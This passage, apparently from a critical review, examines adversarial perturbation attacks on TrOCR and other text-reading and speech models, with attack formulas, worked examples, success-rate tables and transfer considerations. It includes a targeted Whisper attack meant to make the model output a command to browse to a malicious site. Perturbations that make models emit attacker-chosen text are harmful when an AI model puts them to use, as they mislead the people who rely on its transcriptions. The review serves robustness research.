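Black-box attacks have had more mixed results. Sun and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only its text output. They measured similarity to the clean transcription as twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts, and counted an attack as successful if the similarity was no more than 0.05. For two texts of 1,000 characters, that allows at most 50 matching characters. None of the nine pages completed in their untargeted pilot met this threshold, although on some demonstration pages the model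 repeated itself, stopped early or output parts of its instructions.

The attacker here was much weaker and the test stricter than in the TrOCR study, so we can infer little from the failure about how well gradient-based attacks would work on DeepSeek-OCR. It does suggest that Beerens and Higham passed a CER of 1 so easily partly because they had the model's weights.

To stop students from feeding assignments to chatbots, Salaun, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *AIRRI*, combined visible changes such as stripes, spots and altered spacing. These changes raised the CER of GOT-OCR2, a transformer-based reader, from 30.7% to 48.1% on nine university assignments and from 0.8% to 90.4% on a set of school reading passages. The same model and family of changes gave very different results on two collections of printed English, which is a good reason not to assume that the IAM curves hold for other handwriting.

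They also tried three black-box attacks. One of them, RayS, stops when it finds a perturbation within the permitted size that changes the output. Under that rule, as with C&W's penalty, one wrong character and a page of nonsense count equally as successes. RayS did less damage than ADBA, which can keep querying the model after finding such a perturbation, though the two attacks also differ in other ways.

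The TrOCR study seems to have changed little before publication. Beerens and Higham posted no revised preprint after November 2023, and the abstract of their accepted article describes the same attacks and findings in almost the same words. The abstract mentions neither a noise control nor PGD. In a July 2026 blog post about the journal's theme issue, Higham (2026) uses the robot sentence again and calls the system that misread it state-of-the-art. That description of TrOCR was fair in 2021, but newer handwriting recognition models are more accurate, and their resistance to these attacks is unknown.

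The experiment wouldn't be difficult to repeat. The model's weights are public, the paper gives the formulas and most of the settings, and its authors promised to release their code on publication. The main missing detail is the maximum output length, which determines how far above 1 the CER can go. A new study should fix this length in advance and report it.

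## Making the model output a chosen text

Beerens and Higham used a sentence slightly adapted from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, "A robot may not injure a human being". To change "not" to "now", they ran a targeted version of C&W with the whole sentence "A robot may now injure a human being" as the target. TrOCR transcribed the perturbed scan exactly as the target sentence.

The demonstration proves that such an attack is possible on a scan from outside IAM. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because Beerens and Higham don't report how many sentences or targets they tried. The example is also a favourable one, because "not" and "now" differ by one letter and each is probably a single token. "May now injure" is also ordinary English, so the surrounding words don't make "now" much less likely. Turning "not" into "must" would probably be much harder.

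### Why it is hard to change only one token

In the robot sentence, "now" must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, and the rest of the sentence must stay the same. The attack would fail if the model output "A robot may now injure a human bean". Each position adds a condition, and changing a pixel to satisfy one condition may violate another, because self-attention lets any pixel affect any token.

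The decoder also makes the attack harder, because it predicts each token from both the image and the tokens already written. When "not" turns into "now", the logits of every later token jump, even if the image has barely changed. "Injure" fits well after either word, but if the target were "A robot may nor injure a human being", the decoder might well write something else after "nor".

An attacker can avoid this jump by giving the decoder the target text from the start. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) does this to attack a model that captions photographs. Beerens and Higham instead define their logits using TrOCR's own output, so their C&W and Backward Error attacks seem to have worked on the logits for later tokens computed after "not" until TrOCR actually output "now".

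### Reversing FGSM and C&W

Targeted FGSM uses the loss for the target text, with a minus sign in front of the step:

Δx = −δ · sign(∇ₓ Σₜ ℓₜ), where ℓₜ = −log p(zₜ)

Here zₜ is the target token at position t. Suppose "now" has a probability of 0.001 on the clean image and every other target token has 0.98. Their weights in the gradient are then 0.999 and 0.02, a ratio of about fifty to one. The step therefore mostly raises the probability of "now" and does little to keep the other target tokens probable. Since FGSM takes only one step, it can't correct any drop in their probabilities.

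C&W reverses its penalty, which becomes the amount by which each target token trails the best alternative:

Σₜ max(0, max_{j≠zₜ} hₜ(j) − hₜ(zₜ))

If "not" has a logit of 10 and the target "now" has 6, the penalty is 4. The other tokens already match the target, so they add nothing. If a step changes one of them, its penalty becomes positive again and the next gradient pushes it back towards its target.

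Beerens and Higham had to raise c, the weight of the penalty, from 0.05 to 15. With c = 0.05, a gap of 4 adds only 0.2 to the objective, so leaving the image unchanged scores better than any perturbation with a squared length above 0.2. On a line of 1,800 by 120 pixels, that limit is a quarter of a grey level per pixel, or ε ≈ 0.001. With c = 15, the same gap adds 60, and the perturbation's length hardly matters until the target text appears.

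They also allowed up to 50 iterations instead of 30, though most searches didn't need that many. They stopped each search as soon as TrOCR output the target, because the objective tended to get worse afterwards.

The random starting perturbation had to be a hundred times larger, at 0.002 per pixel. That is half a grey level, or ε ≈ 0.0022 on a typical scan. The successful perturbations were near ε = 0.003, so if the search kept the initial noise, more than half of their squared length was random. Beerens and Higham attribute the size of the final perturbations to the starting one, since the search was poor at shrinking it.

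Beerens and Higham found that the larger start produced more successes, but they don't explain why. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends several random starting points per image, because a single search can get stuck. Beerens and Higham describe only one start per line, so trying more might also have led to more successes.

### The Backward Error attack

The third attack is named after *backward error*, a term from numerical analysis. When a program returns an inexact answer, the backward error is the smallest change to the input that would make the answer exact. For example, if a calculator gives 1.4 as the square root of 2, the backward error is 0.04, because 1.4 is the exact square root of 1.96. James Wilkinson developed and popularised this kind of analysis in the 1950s to study rounding errors.

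*Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* (Beuzeville et al., 2021) describes an attack on neural networks in which the attacker picks a wrong answer and looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the network give it. This problem usually can't be solved exactly, so the attack solves it for a linear approximation of the network.

In *Adversarial Ink*, Beerens and Higham (2023) extended the method to perturbations that change only the ink of a handwritten digit. Their digit attacks required the target label to score at least as high as each of the other nine. Doing the same for TrOCR would take a separate gradient for each of about 64,000 tokens, so they compared the target only with the token TrOCR currently outputs.

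The TrOCR version repeats these steps five times:

1. Compute the logits of the current token and the target token, and the gradient of each with respect to the pixels.
2. Find the smallest total perturbation that would bring the target level with the current token if the model were linear.
3. Move half of the way there (a step size of 0.5).

The half steps are a precaution, because the linear approximation gets worse with distance. Recomputing the current token at each iteration also helps. If "now" scores higher than "not" but a third token scores higher than both, the next iteration compares "now" with that third token.

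### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The slopes give the change in each logit per unit of brightness:

| Token | Logit | Slope for pixel 1 | Slope for pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| now | 8 | −20 | −15 |

"Not" leads by a = 1, and the slopes of its lead are b = (30, 40). The perturbation has to satisfy

1 + 30Δx₁ + 40Δx₂ ≤ 0

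Bastounis and colleagues prove that the shortest solution to a constraint of this kind is

Δx = −(a / ‖b‖₂²) · b

The length of b is 50, so Δx = −(1/2,500) · (30, 40) = (−0.012, −0.016). This darkens the first pixel by about three grey levels and the second by about four. The logit of "not" falls to 8.48 and the logit of "now" rises to 8.48. The length of the perturbation is 1/50 = 0.02. Darkening only the second pixel could also make the logits equal, but would take a larger change of 0.025.

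The first iteration goes halfway, to (−0.006, −0.008), and cuts the lead to 0.5. Each later iteration halves the lead again. After five iterations, "not" still leads by 1/32, or about 0.03, so in a perfectly linear model the attack stops just short of its target. This did no harm in the experiment, because Beerens and Higham then tried each perturbation at many sizes.

With a single constraint, Backward Error uses the same calculation as DeepFool but targets a chosen token instead of the runner-up. The methods differ more when several tokens have to change, because Backward Error looks for one perturbation that satisfies all the constraints together, while DeepFool adds up separate steps.

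The perturbation in this example can also change other words in the sentence. Suppose "injure" leads its own runner-up by 0.5, and that lead has a slope of 20 for each pixel. The perturbation reduces the lead by 20 × 0.028 = 0.56, so the runner-up replaces "injure". Scaling the perturbation down doesn't help, because "injure" is replaced at 89% of the full size, before "now" has caught up.

A second constraint to protect "injure" would give (0, −0.025), which is 25% longer and just satisfies both conditions. Beerens and Higham's version constrains only the positions where the initial output differed from the target. This probably lowered its success rate, since one error anywhere in the line counts as a failure.

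### The test on 1,861 lines

For each IAM test line, Beerens and Higham created a target text by replacing one randomly chosen token with the tenth most likely token at that position and leaving the rest unchanged. The attack succeeded on a line if TrOCR's output matched the target exactly (a CER of zero).

They tried every FGSM and Backward Error perturbation at 130 values of ε, from 0 to 0.0039, and counted it as a success if it worked at any of those values. The C&W perturbations stopped working when rescaled, so they tested those only at the size the search had produced.

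| Attack | Sizes tested per line | Success rate | Lines (approx.) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 1 | 25.7% | 478 | ±2.0 points |
| FGSM | 130 | 8.5% | 158 | ±1.3 points |
| Backward Error | 130 | 8.4% | 156 | ±1.3 points |

FGSM and Backward Error are about two lines apart, so the test can't show which is better. Backward Error did better at the smallest sizes and FGSM then caught up. The lead of C&W over both is far larger than the margins. (The margins treat the lines as independent. They come from only 128 writers, about 15 lines each, so the true margins are probably somewhat wider.)

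An attack counts as successful if it works at any tested perturbation size, which gives FGSM and Backward Error many chances per line but C&W only one. C&W still succeeded about three times as often, so its real advantage is probably larger than the table shows. The rule is reasonable for a white-box attacker, who can try every size privately and submit only the image that works.

However, saving the image would round it to whole grey levels and remove most of these choices. The 130 FGSM versions of a typical line would reduce to two: the original scan and one changed by a single grey level. The 8.5% would then be based on one attempt per line and would probably fall.

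The two-pixel example also suggests why a C&W perturbation stops working when it is rescaled. If "injure" had led by 0.6 instead of 0.5, the attack would have worked, but only between 100% and 107% of its calculated size. Below that range, TrOCR would still output "not", and above it, TrOCR would no longer output "injure". C&W stops at its first success, so it probably ends close to the edge of such a range.

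Beerens and Higham conclude that TrOCR is somewhat less vulnerable to targeted attacks than to untargeted ones. That is surely right, because any successful targeted attack also makes the output wrong, but their results don't show how large the difference is. They measured the untargeted attacks by mean CER and the targeted ones by the share of lines whose output matched the chosen text, which was 25.7%. The share of lines with at least one new error under the untargeted attacks would be easier to compare with that figure.

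### Would a more determined attacker do better?

The attack would probably succeed more often if it ran for more than 50 iterations. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* tried 20 values of c for each image and ran 10,000 iterations for each value, up to 4,000 times as many in total. With the penalty that Beerens and Higham adapted, its attack reached the chosen label on every digit image tested.

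A classifier outputs only one label, so the caption experiment by Chen and colleagues is a closer comparison. They used 1,000 iterations and a five-step search for c. The model output the exact target caption in 95.8% of cases. In one example, it captioned a photograph of a stop sign "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

This is good evidence that generating text one token at a time doesn't in itself protect a model. But attacks on TrOCR may not reach 95.8%, because the captioning model was older and had a different kind of encoder, and the target captions were ones it had generated for other photographs, so they were all sentences it was likely to produce. Replacing a random token with the tenth most likely one, by contrast, often doesn't produce a sentence.

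Chen and colleagues also kept adjusting the perturbation until each target word's logit was at least one higher than any other word's. This margin would be worth adding to the TrOCR attack, since the perturbation might then still work after rescaling and rounding.

Using c = 15 for every line may also have made the attack less effective. *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* (2018) altered photographs of single words to try to make the model output a common word of the same length. With some fixed values of its balancing constant, the attack still succeeded but took much longer and needed larger perturbations.

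A less strict definition of success would also raise the rate. Chen and colleagues succeeded even more often when they required only certain keywords, in any position, than when they required whole captions. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) fixes some words of the caption and leaves the others free. Beerens and Higham don't report how often the chosen token appeared with an error elsewhere in the line. Someone who wants to change the amount on an invoice may not care about a lost comma, so a tester should report how often the chosen token appears as well as how often the whole line is exactly as intended.

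### The choice of target

Beerens and Higham chose the tenth most likely token so that the targets would be of similar difficulty. They present it as one representative choice and suggest trying others. Targets of equal rank can still differ in difficulty, because the tenth token's logit might be 4 below the top token's when the prediction is uncertain and 12 below when it is confident. Reporting the success rate against this gap would be more informative.

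The tenth token's meaning is also arbitrary. For "Brown" it might be "Brawn", "brown" or a fragment of an unrelated word. Some of these would mislead a reader, some would be harmless and some obvious nonsense. The 25.7% includes all three kinds, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Song and Shmatikov attacked Tesseract by trying to make it read a word as its opposite. They took 120 pairs of similarly spelled antonyms, such as "hire" and "fire" or "overtly" and "covertly", from the dictionary database WordNet. Both words in a pair had to be the same part of speech, so that the altered sentence stayed grammatical. Tesseract output the opposite word in between 79% and 97% of cases, depending on the font. Targets for TrOCR can be chosen the same way, but these success rates don't apply to it because they were measured on single printed words and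 an older design of reader.

The altered text still has to be checked for sense. Song and Shmatikov give the example of "They carelessly fired the barn", which becomes absurd if "fired" is replaced with "hired". The facts in the text must also agree with each other. In one email, they changed "Tuesday, May 19" to "Thursday, May 21" because changing only the weekday would have produced a date that didn't exist that year.

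An attacker is also more likely to succeed when more than one target is acceptable. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest one. The TrOCR test is closest to the random case. In a line of eleven tokens, replacing one token with any of its second to tenth most likely alternatives gives about a hundred possible targets. An attacker who would accept any damaging change could try all the harmful ones and would probably succeed on more than a quarter of lines, but one who needs a particular 3 to become an 8 has only one target.

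The test doesn't cover edits that change the number of tokens, as turning "£100" into "£1,000" might. Every later token would shift by one position, and C&W would count almost all of them as wrong from the start.

### Targeted attacks on newer models

Results for newer models that read images vary widely. The black-box attack by Sun and colleagues on DeepSeek-OCR never produced a chosen text. Its targeted runs on Chinese pages left the output unchanged. On a demonstration page, it shortened the output from 4,182 characters to 1,151 but didn't produce the requested phrase.

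An attack counted as successful only if the difference from the target text fell to 5% of its starting value. When the target differs from a 2,000-character page in only three characters, one remaining error is a third of the original difference, so the output has to match the target exactly. The attacker also had at most 181 queries per page, so this failure, like the untargeted one, is weak evidence about white-box attacks.

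Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, computed perturbations of up to 16 grey levels that were meant to make general vision-language models output a chosen phrase. They measured disruption and control separately. Of 6,615 responses, 66.4% changed, but only two contained the phrase word for word. Counting every changed response as a success would therefore have greatly overstated how often the attack achieved its aim. The task was much harder than Beerens and Higham's because the perturbations were not fitted to the individual photograph or question. The few partial or complete successes were mostly on screenshots and images of documents, where the model had text to transcribe anyway.

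Success also depends heavily on the model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded about 2% of the time at every perturbation size, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted small perturbations but became increasingly vulnerable to larger ones. TrOCR's 25.7% is therefore a poor guide to how another handwriting model would do.

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports targeted attacks on Qwen3-VL that change pixel values by no more than four grey levels. Each attack starts with a source picture and a target picture, and resizes the target so that the model divides both into matching pieces. A second language model judges whether Qwen3-VL's answers fit the target, which is a looser test than an exact match.

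Using a second image as the target might work well against TrOCR. The attacker could write out the robot sentence with "now" in it, run that image through the encoder, and perturb the original scan until the encoder's vectors for the two images are close. The decoder receives the image only through these vectors, so a close enough match would produce the whole target sentence, including the words after "now". No one appears to have tried this on a model that reads handwriting.

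## Why a small image change can rewrite a whole line

TrOCR predicts each token from the encoder's vectors and the text it has already written. An attack changes the vectors, and once that causes a wrong token, TrOCR predicts the later tokens from text that contains the error. A small change to the image can therefore cause many errors in the line.

### From shifted vectors to the first wrong token

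A small change to the pixels slightly changes each patch's vector. Self-attention then spreads these changes, so all 578 vectors that reach the decoder may differ slightly from those of the clean image.

For each token, the decoder takes an average of value vectors, Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ. If the attack turns the weights w into w′ and the values v into v′, the average changes by

Σⱼ (w′ⱼ − wⱼ)vⱼ + Σⱼ w′ⱼ(v′ⱼ − vⱼ)

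The first sum is the effect of attending to different parts of the image, and the second is the effect of getting different information from the same parts. Because of the second effect, the decoder can write the wrong letters even when it attends to the right parts of the image.

*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports evidence that the content of the values matters in vision-language models. In experiments on pairs of images that differ in a single character, replacing the values for that character with those from the other image moved the next token's logits towards the other character.

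Less is known about TrOCR. Borkar and Smith (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether the spread of the decoder's attention over the image helps to predict transcription errors. They found no improvement, with an accuracy of 84.1% using only the probabilities of the output tokens and 84.0% with attention added. However, they examined only one of the decoder's 192 attention heads, and they studied ordinary errors, not attacks. No one seems to have measured which of the two sums causes more of the errors in an attack.

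### A three-token example

Suppose a line begins "clear water flowed". In joined-up writing "cl" looks much like "d", so "dear" is a close rival for the first token. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each logit as an image score plus a language score, which depends on the text so far. (A real decoder mixes the two in a more complicated way, and all the numbers here are invented.)

On the clean image, "clear" has a logit of 8.0 and "dear" 7.2. The attack changes these to 7.5 and 7.7, so the decoder writes "dear". Now suppose the attack leaves the image scores for the other two words exactly as they were:

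| Token | Image score | Logit after the correct text | Logit after the wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 6.0 | 6.0 + 3.0 = **9.0** | 6.0 + 0.5 = 6.5 |
| Walter | 4.5 | 4.5 + 0.5 = 5.0 | 4.5 + 3.0 = **7.5** |
| flowed | 6.0 | 6.0 + 3.0 = **9.0** | 6.0 + 0.5 = 6.5 |
| followed | 5.0 | 5.0 + 1.0 = 6.0 | 5.0 + 2.5 = **7.5** |

After "clear", the decoder writes "water" and then "flowed". If it misreads "clear" as "dear", it writes "Walter" and then "followed", although the image still matches the correct words better. The first mistake alone would have been two edits in 18 characters, a CER of 11%. "Dear Walter followed" is six edits away from the correct line, ignoring the capital D, which is a CER of 33%.

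An error spreads this way only if the wrong token's lead in the language score is larger than the right token's lead in the image score. If clearer handwriting gave "water" an image lead of 3.0 instead of 1.5, it would beat "Walter" by 0.5 even after "dear", and the decoder would return to the correct text.

A real attack, however, perturbs the whole line. If it also took 1.0 off that lead of 3.0, "Walter" would lead by 0.5. After "clear", "water" would still lead by 4.5 despite the same loss. Damage to the image and the text can therefore combine to cause an error that neither would cause alone.

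### Whether errors spread in real decoders

Li and colleagues trained TrOCR to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, so its training on text recognition gave it no practice in continuing from a mistake. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use *exposure bias*, and they disagree about how much harm it does.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) compares the number of errors in generated text with the number expected at a constant error rate per step, and finds that errors accumulate. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, find that exposure bias is partly responsible for invented translations of text from an unfamiliar field. By contrast, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that language models given shuffled or random openings still produced text of reasonable quality.

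That is less reassuring for handwriting. A language model has recovered if it returns to sensible English, but a transcription also has to match the page, so a sensible phrase like "Dear Walter followed" can still be wrong.

Experiments on handwriting models suggest that training with deliberate errors in the earlier tokens helps. *DAN* (2022), a model that reads whole pages, was trained with 20% of those tokens replaced at random. Meyer, Guichard and colleagues (2026), in *N-gram Injection into Transformers for Dynamic Language Model Adaptation*, used a rate of 10% for their own small word reader. Without the deliberate errors, its CER rose from 6.8% to 10.3% on familiar kinds of words and from 10.1% to 16.5% on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues don't describe any such step for TrOCR.

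An attack on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, comes closer to showing that one early decision can redirect a whole output. Whisper is also an encoder-decoder transformer, and its multilingual versions identify the language before they transcribe. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, computed perturbations designed only to make Whisper identify the wrong language. At a relative size of about 0.006, these raised the word error rate by 16 to 60 percentage points, even for well-represented languages such as English and Italian. Some of this damage may have come from the perturbations disturbing the transcription directly, rather than from the wrong language label.

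Running each perturbed image through TrOCR twice would be a simple way to measure how much errors spread. In the first run, the decoder continues from its own output. In the second, it receives the correct earlier tokens at every position. Tokens that are wrong only in the first run are errors caused by earlier errors. Beerens and Higham don't report this comparison, so the share of their CER that came from spreading is unknown.

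### Does knowledge of English fill in for missing ink?

Borkar and Smith's main experiment counts against the simplest version of the idea that the attack weakens the evidence from the image and the decoder guesses the rest from its knowledge of English. They converted IAM lines to pure black and white, erased randomly chosen letters, and trained versions of the base TrOCR model with and without such gaps. The model trained only on intact lines restored 157 of 2,800 erased characters, or 5.6%. Adding a damaged copy of every training line raised this to 1,844, or 65.9%.

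TrOCR can evidently learn to fill a gap from context, but it doesn't do so by default, probably because blank paper normally means there is no letter there. The model that wasn't trained on gaps still tended to write real words that fitted the remaining ink. It read "different than" with a gap as `"f frequent than`, and "classic features" as "dc pictures".

The model read "features" as "pictures" even though none of the word's letters were missing. The error may have spread from "dc", or it may be an ordinary misreading, because this model got 22% of the intact characters wrong. In another example, it read "she" as "the" at the start of a line whose gap came four words later, so the decoder can't have carried that error over from the gap.

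Other experiments show that TrOCR's design does depend on familiar wording. Meyer and colleagues retrained the small model on single words from IAM, with characters as tokens, and tested it on words with letter pairs unlike those in its training words. Its CER was 21.4%, compared with 6.7% on familiar kinds of words from the same collection. When they only kept the training and test vocabularies separate, the CER was 12.9%, compared with 6.3%.

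Part of the larger gap could be visual, since an unfamiliar letter pair in joined handwriting is also an unfamiliar shape. The published TrOCR also had far more training text than this version. Still, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, based on eight other models and 336 tests on unfamiliar collections. In those tests, differences in text affected accuracy most, followed by differences in appearance.

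In *Pay Attention to What You Read* (2020), adding a separate language model to a transformer that reads handwriting lowered its character error rate only from 4.67% to 4.66%, perhaps because the decoder had already learned what the language model would have added.

Newer readers show the same dependence on printed text, where the letters are perfectly clear:

- *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tested 15 vision-language model configurations on images made to tempt them into writing the expected word instead of the printed one. On average they did so 26% of the time, with a range from 8% to 59%.
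- Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, replaced ordinary text with random letters. DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88% to 20% in the mode that represents a page with the fewest vectors, and from 98% to 62% in the largest of the three modes they tested. PaddleOCR-v5, which doesn't generate the page as one continuous text, lost only five points.

The difference between DeepSeek-OCR's modes supports the idea that language matters more when the image supplies less information. However, random letters usually take more tokens than ordinary words, so longer output may explain some of the drop.

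Zhang (2026), in *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, blames the decoder more specifically. On photographs of signs and labels, nine specialised text-recognition models were 10 to 18 percentage points less accurate on rare words with rare letter combinations than on words of medium rarity. One model read the misspelled "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES". It was slightly more confident in its wrong answers on the rare words (0.93) than on the medium ones (0.89).

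Zhang's figures only partly support that explanation. A model that doesn't feed its output back into itself had the smallest gap, at 10.5 points, but CRNN, an older model that also lacks this feedback, had the largest, at 17.9. Some of the preference for familiar words must come from something other than the decoder's feedback.

Together, these results fit a narrower account, in which language knowledge helps the model choose among the readings that the ink allows. Erasing a letter removes ink, while an adversarial perturbation makes the existing ink support a different reading. The decoder then continues from that reading. This account is an inference, because none of these experiments used adversarial perturbations.

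WildHandBench, a test of how models read handwritten documents, attributes an error to language whenever the wrong text is more probable than the right one. *DiploMat* (2026) criticises this method because the two texts may simply look alike, as when a model reads "clear" as "dear". *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) describes a more direct method, which estimates how much each output token depends on the image. Applying it to perturbed IAM lines could show whether TrOCR stops using the image under attack or keeps using it and gets the wrong information.

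### From look-alike words to endless loops

Beerens and Higham show only one line at several perturbation sizes. As the perturbation grows, the output changes from look-alike words to coherent but unrelated text, and then to a loop. They did not measure what causes these outputs.

We'd expect a very small perturbation to make the model replace words with look-alikes. It can change a token only when another token is almost as likely, and in handwriting that alternative is usually a word of similar shape.

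**Fluent, unrelated text** probably appears when the perturbation is strong enough to change several tokens early in the line. At each later position, the incorrect tokens with the highest logits are then ones that fit the wrong text. C&W adds to this effect because it compares the correct token with the highest-scoring incorrect one, which favours a plausible replacement.

TrOCR also has no standard way to mark a word as illegible. Borkar and Smith tried to teach it to put square brackets round uncertain letters, but it put them in the wrong places, as in "round a [] doll's house". *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested larger models on writing systems they couldn't read, and they usually produced text in a different writing system instead of leaving the output blank.

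**Loops and over-long output** depend on the end token. Greedy decoding stops only when this token has the highest logit, so a model that ranks it second at every step will run to the maximum length. *Muting Whisper* (2024) shows the opposite failure, in which a 0.64-second sound placed before a recording makes Whisper output the end token immediately and transcribe nothing.

Once a phrase has repeated a few times, the recent text is almost the same at every step. The decoder's queries are then probably almost the same too, so they retrieve much the same information from the encoder's vectors, which never change during decoding. The same token then gets the highest score again. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* links lower exposure bias to less repetition, which fits this explanation.

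Repetition loops also happen without an attack. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) describes general vision-language models that repeat part of a transcription indefinitely. In Zhang's tests, GOT-OCR-2.0 read "LONDON" as "LONDONLONDON". A strong perturbation of TrOCR may trigger a failure that generative text-recognition models are already prone to.

### Are transformers harder to attack than convolutional networks?

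Beerens and Higham cite three studies suggesting that vision transformers are generally more robust than convolutional networks, the older design for image models. They add that attacks developed for convolutional networks still work to some extent on transformers. Their experiments don't include a convolutional network that reads text, so they don't test whether transformers are more robust.

It is hard to compare the robustness of transformers and convolutional networks fairly, because the models often differ in training data, augmentation and size as well as architecture, and any of these differences could affect robustness. An attack developed on convolutional networks may also work poorly on transformers, which would make transformers look safer than they are.

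Even a real robustness advantage in image classification might not carry over to TrOCR. A robust encoder would make the first wrong token less likely, but it wouldn't stop the decoder from making more errors after one. The *TopoReformer* attacks on CRNN, which has a convolutional encoder, don't resolve this because they were tested under different conditions, with other images and attacks.

Li and colleagues trained two models on the same printed receipts, pairing the same RoBERTa decoder with either a convolutional encoder (ResNet-50) or a transformer encoder (DeiT-base). Their F1 scores were close, at 67.0 and 69.2. Attacking both with the same perturbation limits and number of steps would isolate the encoder's effect much better than comparing two unrelated models.

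### Are smaller models harder to attack?

Beerens and Higham chose the small TrOCR model based on the view that smaller models generally resist attack better. They cite three experimental papers, one of them about medical images, and one theoretical paper in support.

Whisper shows the opposite pattern. Olivier and Raj attacked all five sizes with PGD, using 200 steps and 75 English recordings. They give perturbation sizes in decibels, but their formula uses the same ratio as ε, so 40 decibels is ε = 0.01. The table shows word error rates for the multilingual models:

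| Whisper model | Parameters | Clean | Random noise, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Each increase in model size reduced the damage, and the English-only models showed the same pattern. The large model still got about a third of the words wrong. At every size, the computed perturbation did slightly more damage than random noise a hundred times as strong. Whisper used beam search with a width of five, so beam search doesn't reliably prevent this kind of attack.

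The targeted results are less clear. Olivier and Raj tried to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com" and succeeded about 82% of the time with both the tiny and the large multilingual models, but the large model needed perturbations about three times the relative size. They tested only 17 recordings, so one more success would change the rate by six points.

More training data didn't help against the untargeted attack. At ε = 0.01, the small Whisper model had a word error rate of 61.5%, and a similarly sized transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit, trained on far less speech, had a rate of 63.2%.

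Whisper is a better comparison for TrOCR than an image classifier, because it also generates text one token at a time. But Whisper transcribes sound rather than handwriting, and the three TrOCR models differ in more than size, because Li and colleagues built the small one from different image and language models. A stronger encoder might score the right words further above the wrong ones, but with a stronger language model, a wrong word might be more likely to change the words after it. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

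Beerens and Higham didn't test the base or large model, and the Whisper results are a good reason not to assume that either is at least as vulnerable as the small one. Testing them would take little compute. FGSM needs one gradient per line, and at the speed Li and colleagues measured, the large model could transcribe all 1,861 lines at five perturbation sizes in about 36 minutes.

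## Whether the attacks work without the model's weights or on paper

Beerens and Higham attacked TrOCR under ideal conditions. They used the model's weights to compute exact gradients and fed each perturbed line image straight to the model. Their results apply most directly to a service that runs the downloaded model unchanged and accepts line images as files. Many real services differ. The owner may have trained the model further, or other software may crop or compress the image first. If the attacker submits paper, the page must also be scanned.

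### If the owner has trained the model further

When an archive fine-tunes TrOCR on its own manuscripts, outsiders don't have the resulting weights. An attacker can still download the model the archive started from, which has the same architecture and preprocessing, and compute the perturbation on that.

How well a perturbation computed on a public model works against a private one depends on how similar the two models' gradients are. A convenient measure is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If both models are roughly linear over the length of the perturbation, a step along the public model's gradient raises the private model's loss by the cosine times the increase from the best step of the same Euclidean length. With a cosine of 0.5, the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large for the same effect.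 With a cosine of 0.1, it has to be ten times as large, so a change of one grey level becomes a change of ten, which people may start to see.

No one appears to have measured how well attacks computed on the original TrOCR work against a version trained further on other handwriting. A little extra training on similar handwriting probably changes the model's gradients little. Training that takes the model from failing on a script to reading it well, as with Gwalther's Latin poems, must change the model much more. An attacker can make their own copy more like the archive's model by training it on similar handwriting.

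Targeted attacks should lose more effectiveness than untargeted ones without the model's weights or on paper, because they must produce one exact output. The targeted C&W perturbations failed when Beerens and Higham merely rescaled them, even on the model they were computed for.

The owner of a private model has both its weights and the public model's, so they can test in an afternoon whether attacks computed on the public model also work on the private one. The test is to compute FGSM perturbations on the public model, run both models on the perturbed images, and plot their CER curves together.

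### Transfer from a substitute model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one model and uses it on another. This can work because models trained for the same task often rely on similar features of the image. The attacker needs no feedback from the target and may need to submit only one image.

The success of an attack depends heavily on the choice of substitute model. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), the same attack method fooled other models 47% of the time on average with one substitute and 71% with another. Those models match photographs with captions, so the percentages don't apply to models that read handwriting.

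Mathematical formulas are closer to handwriting. In *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition*, Yoshida, Adami and colleagues (2025) took 40 printed formulas and searched for small sets of pixels along the strokes that, when changed, made pix2tex, an open formula reader, give a different output. They then gave the images to ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4 at the time. ChatGPT got the meaning wrong in 70% of the altered images and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack accounts for about 17 more misread formulas out of 40. They didn't compare this with changing the same number of randomly chosen pixels, and today's models read far better than GPT-4 did.

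Attacks that force a model to output a chosen text transfer to other models less well than attacks that only cause errors. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks* (2020), Chen and Xu tested Tesseract on images computed against another model that reads printed text. Tesseract misread them, but it output the chosen text much less often than the original model did. Chen and Xu acknowledge that Tesseract may simply handle noise poorly.

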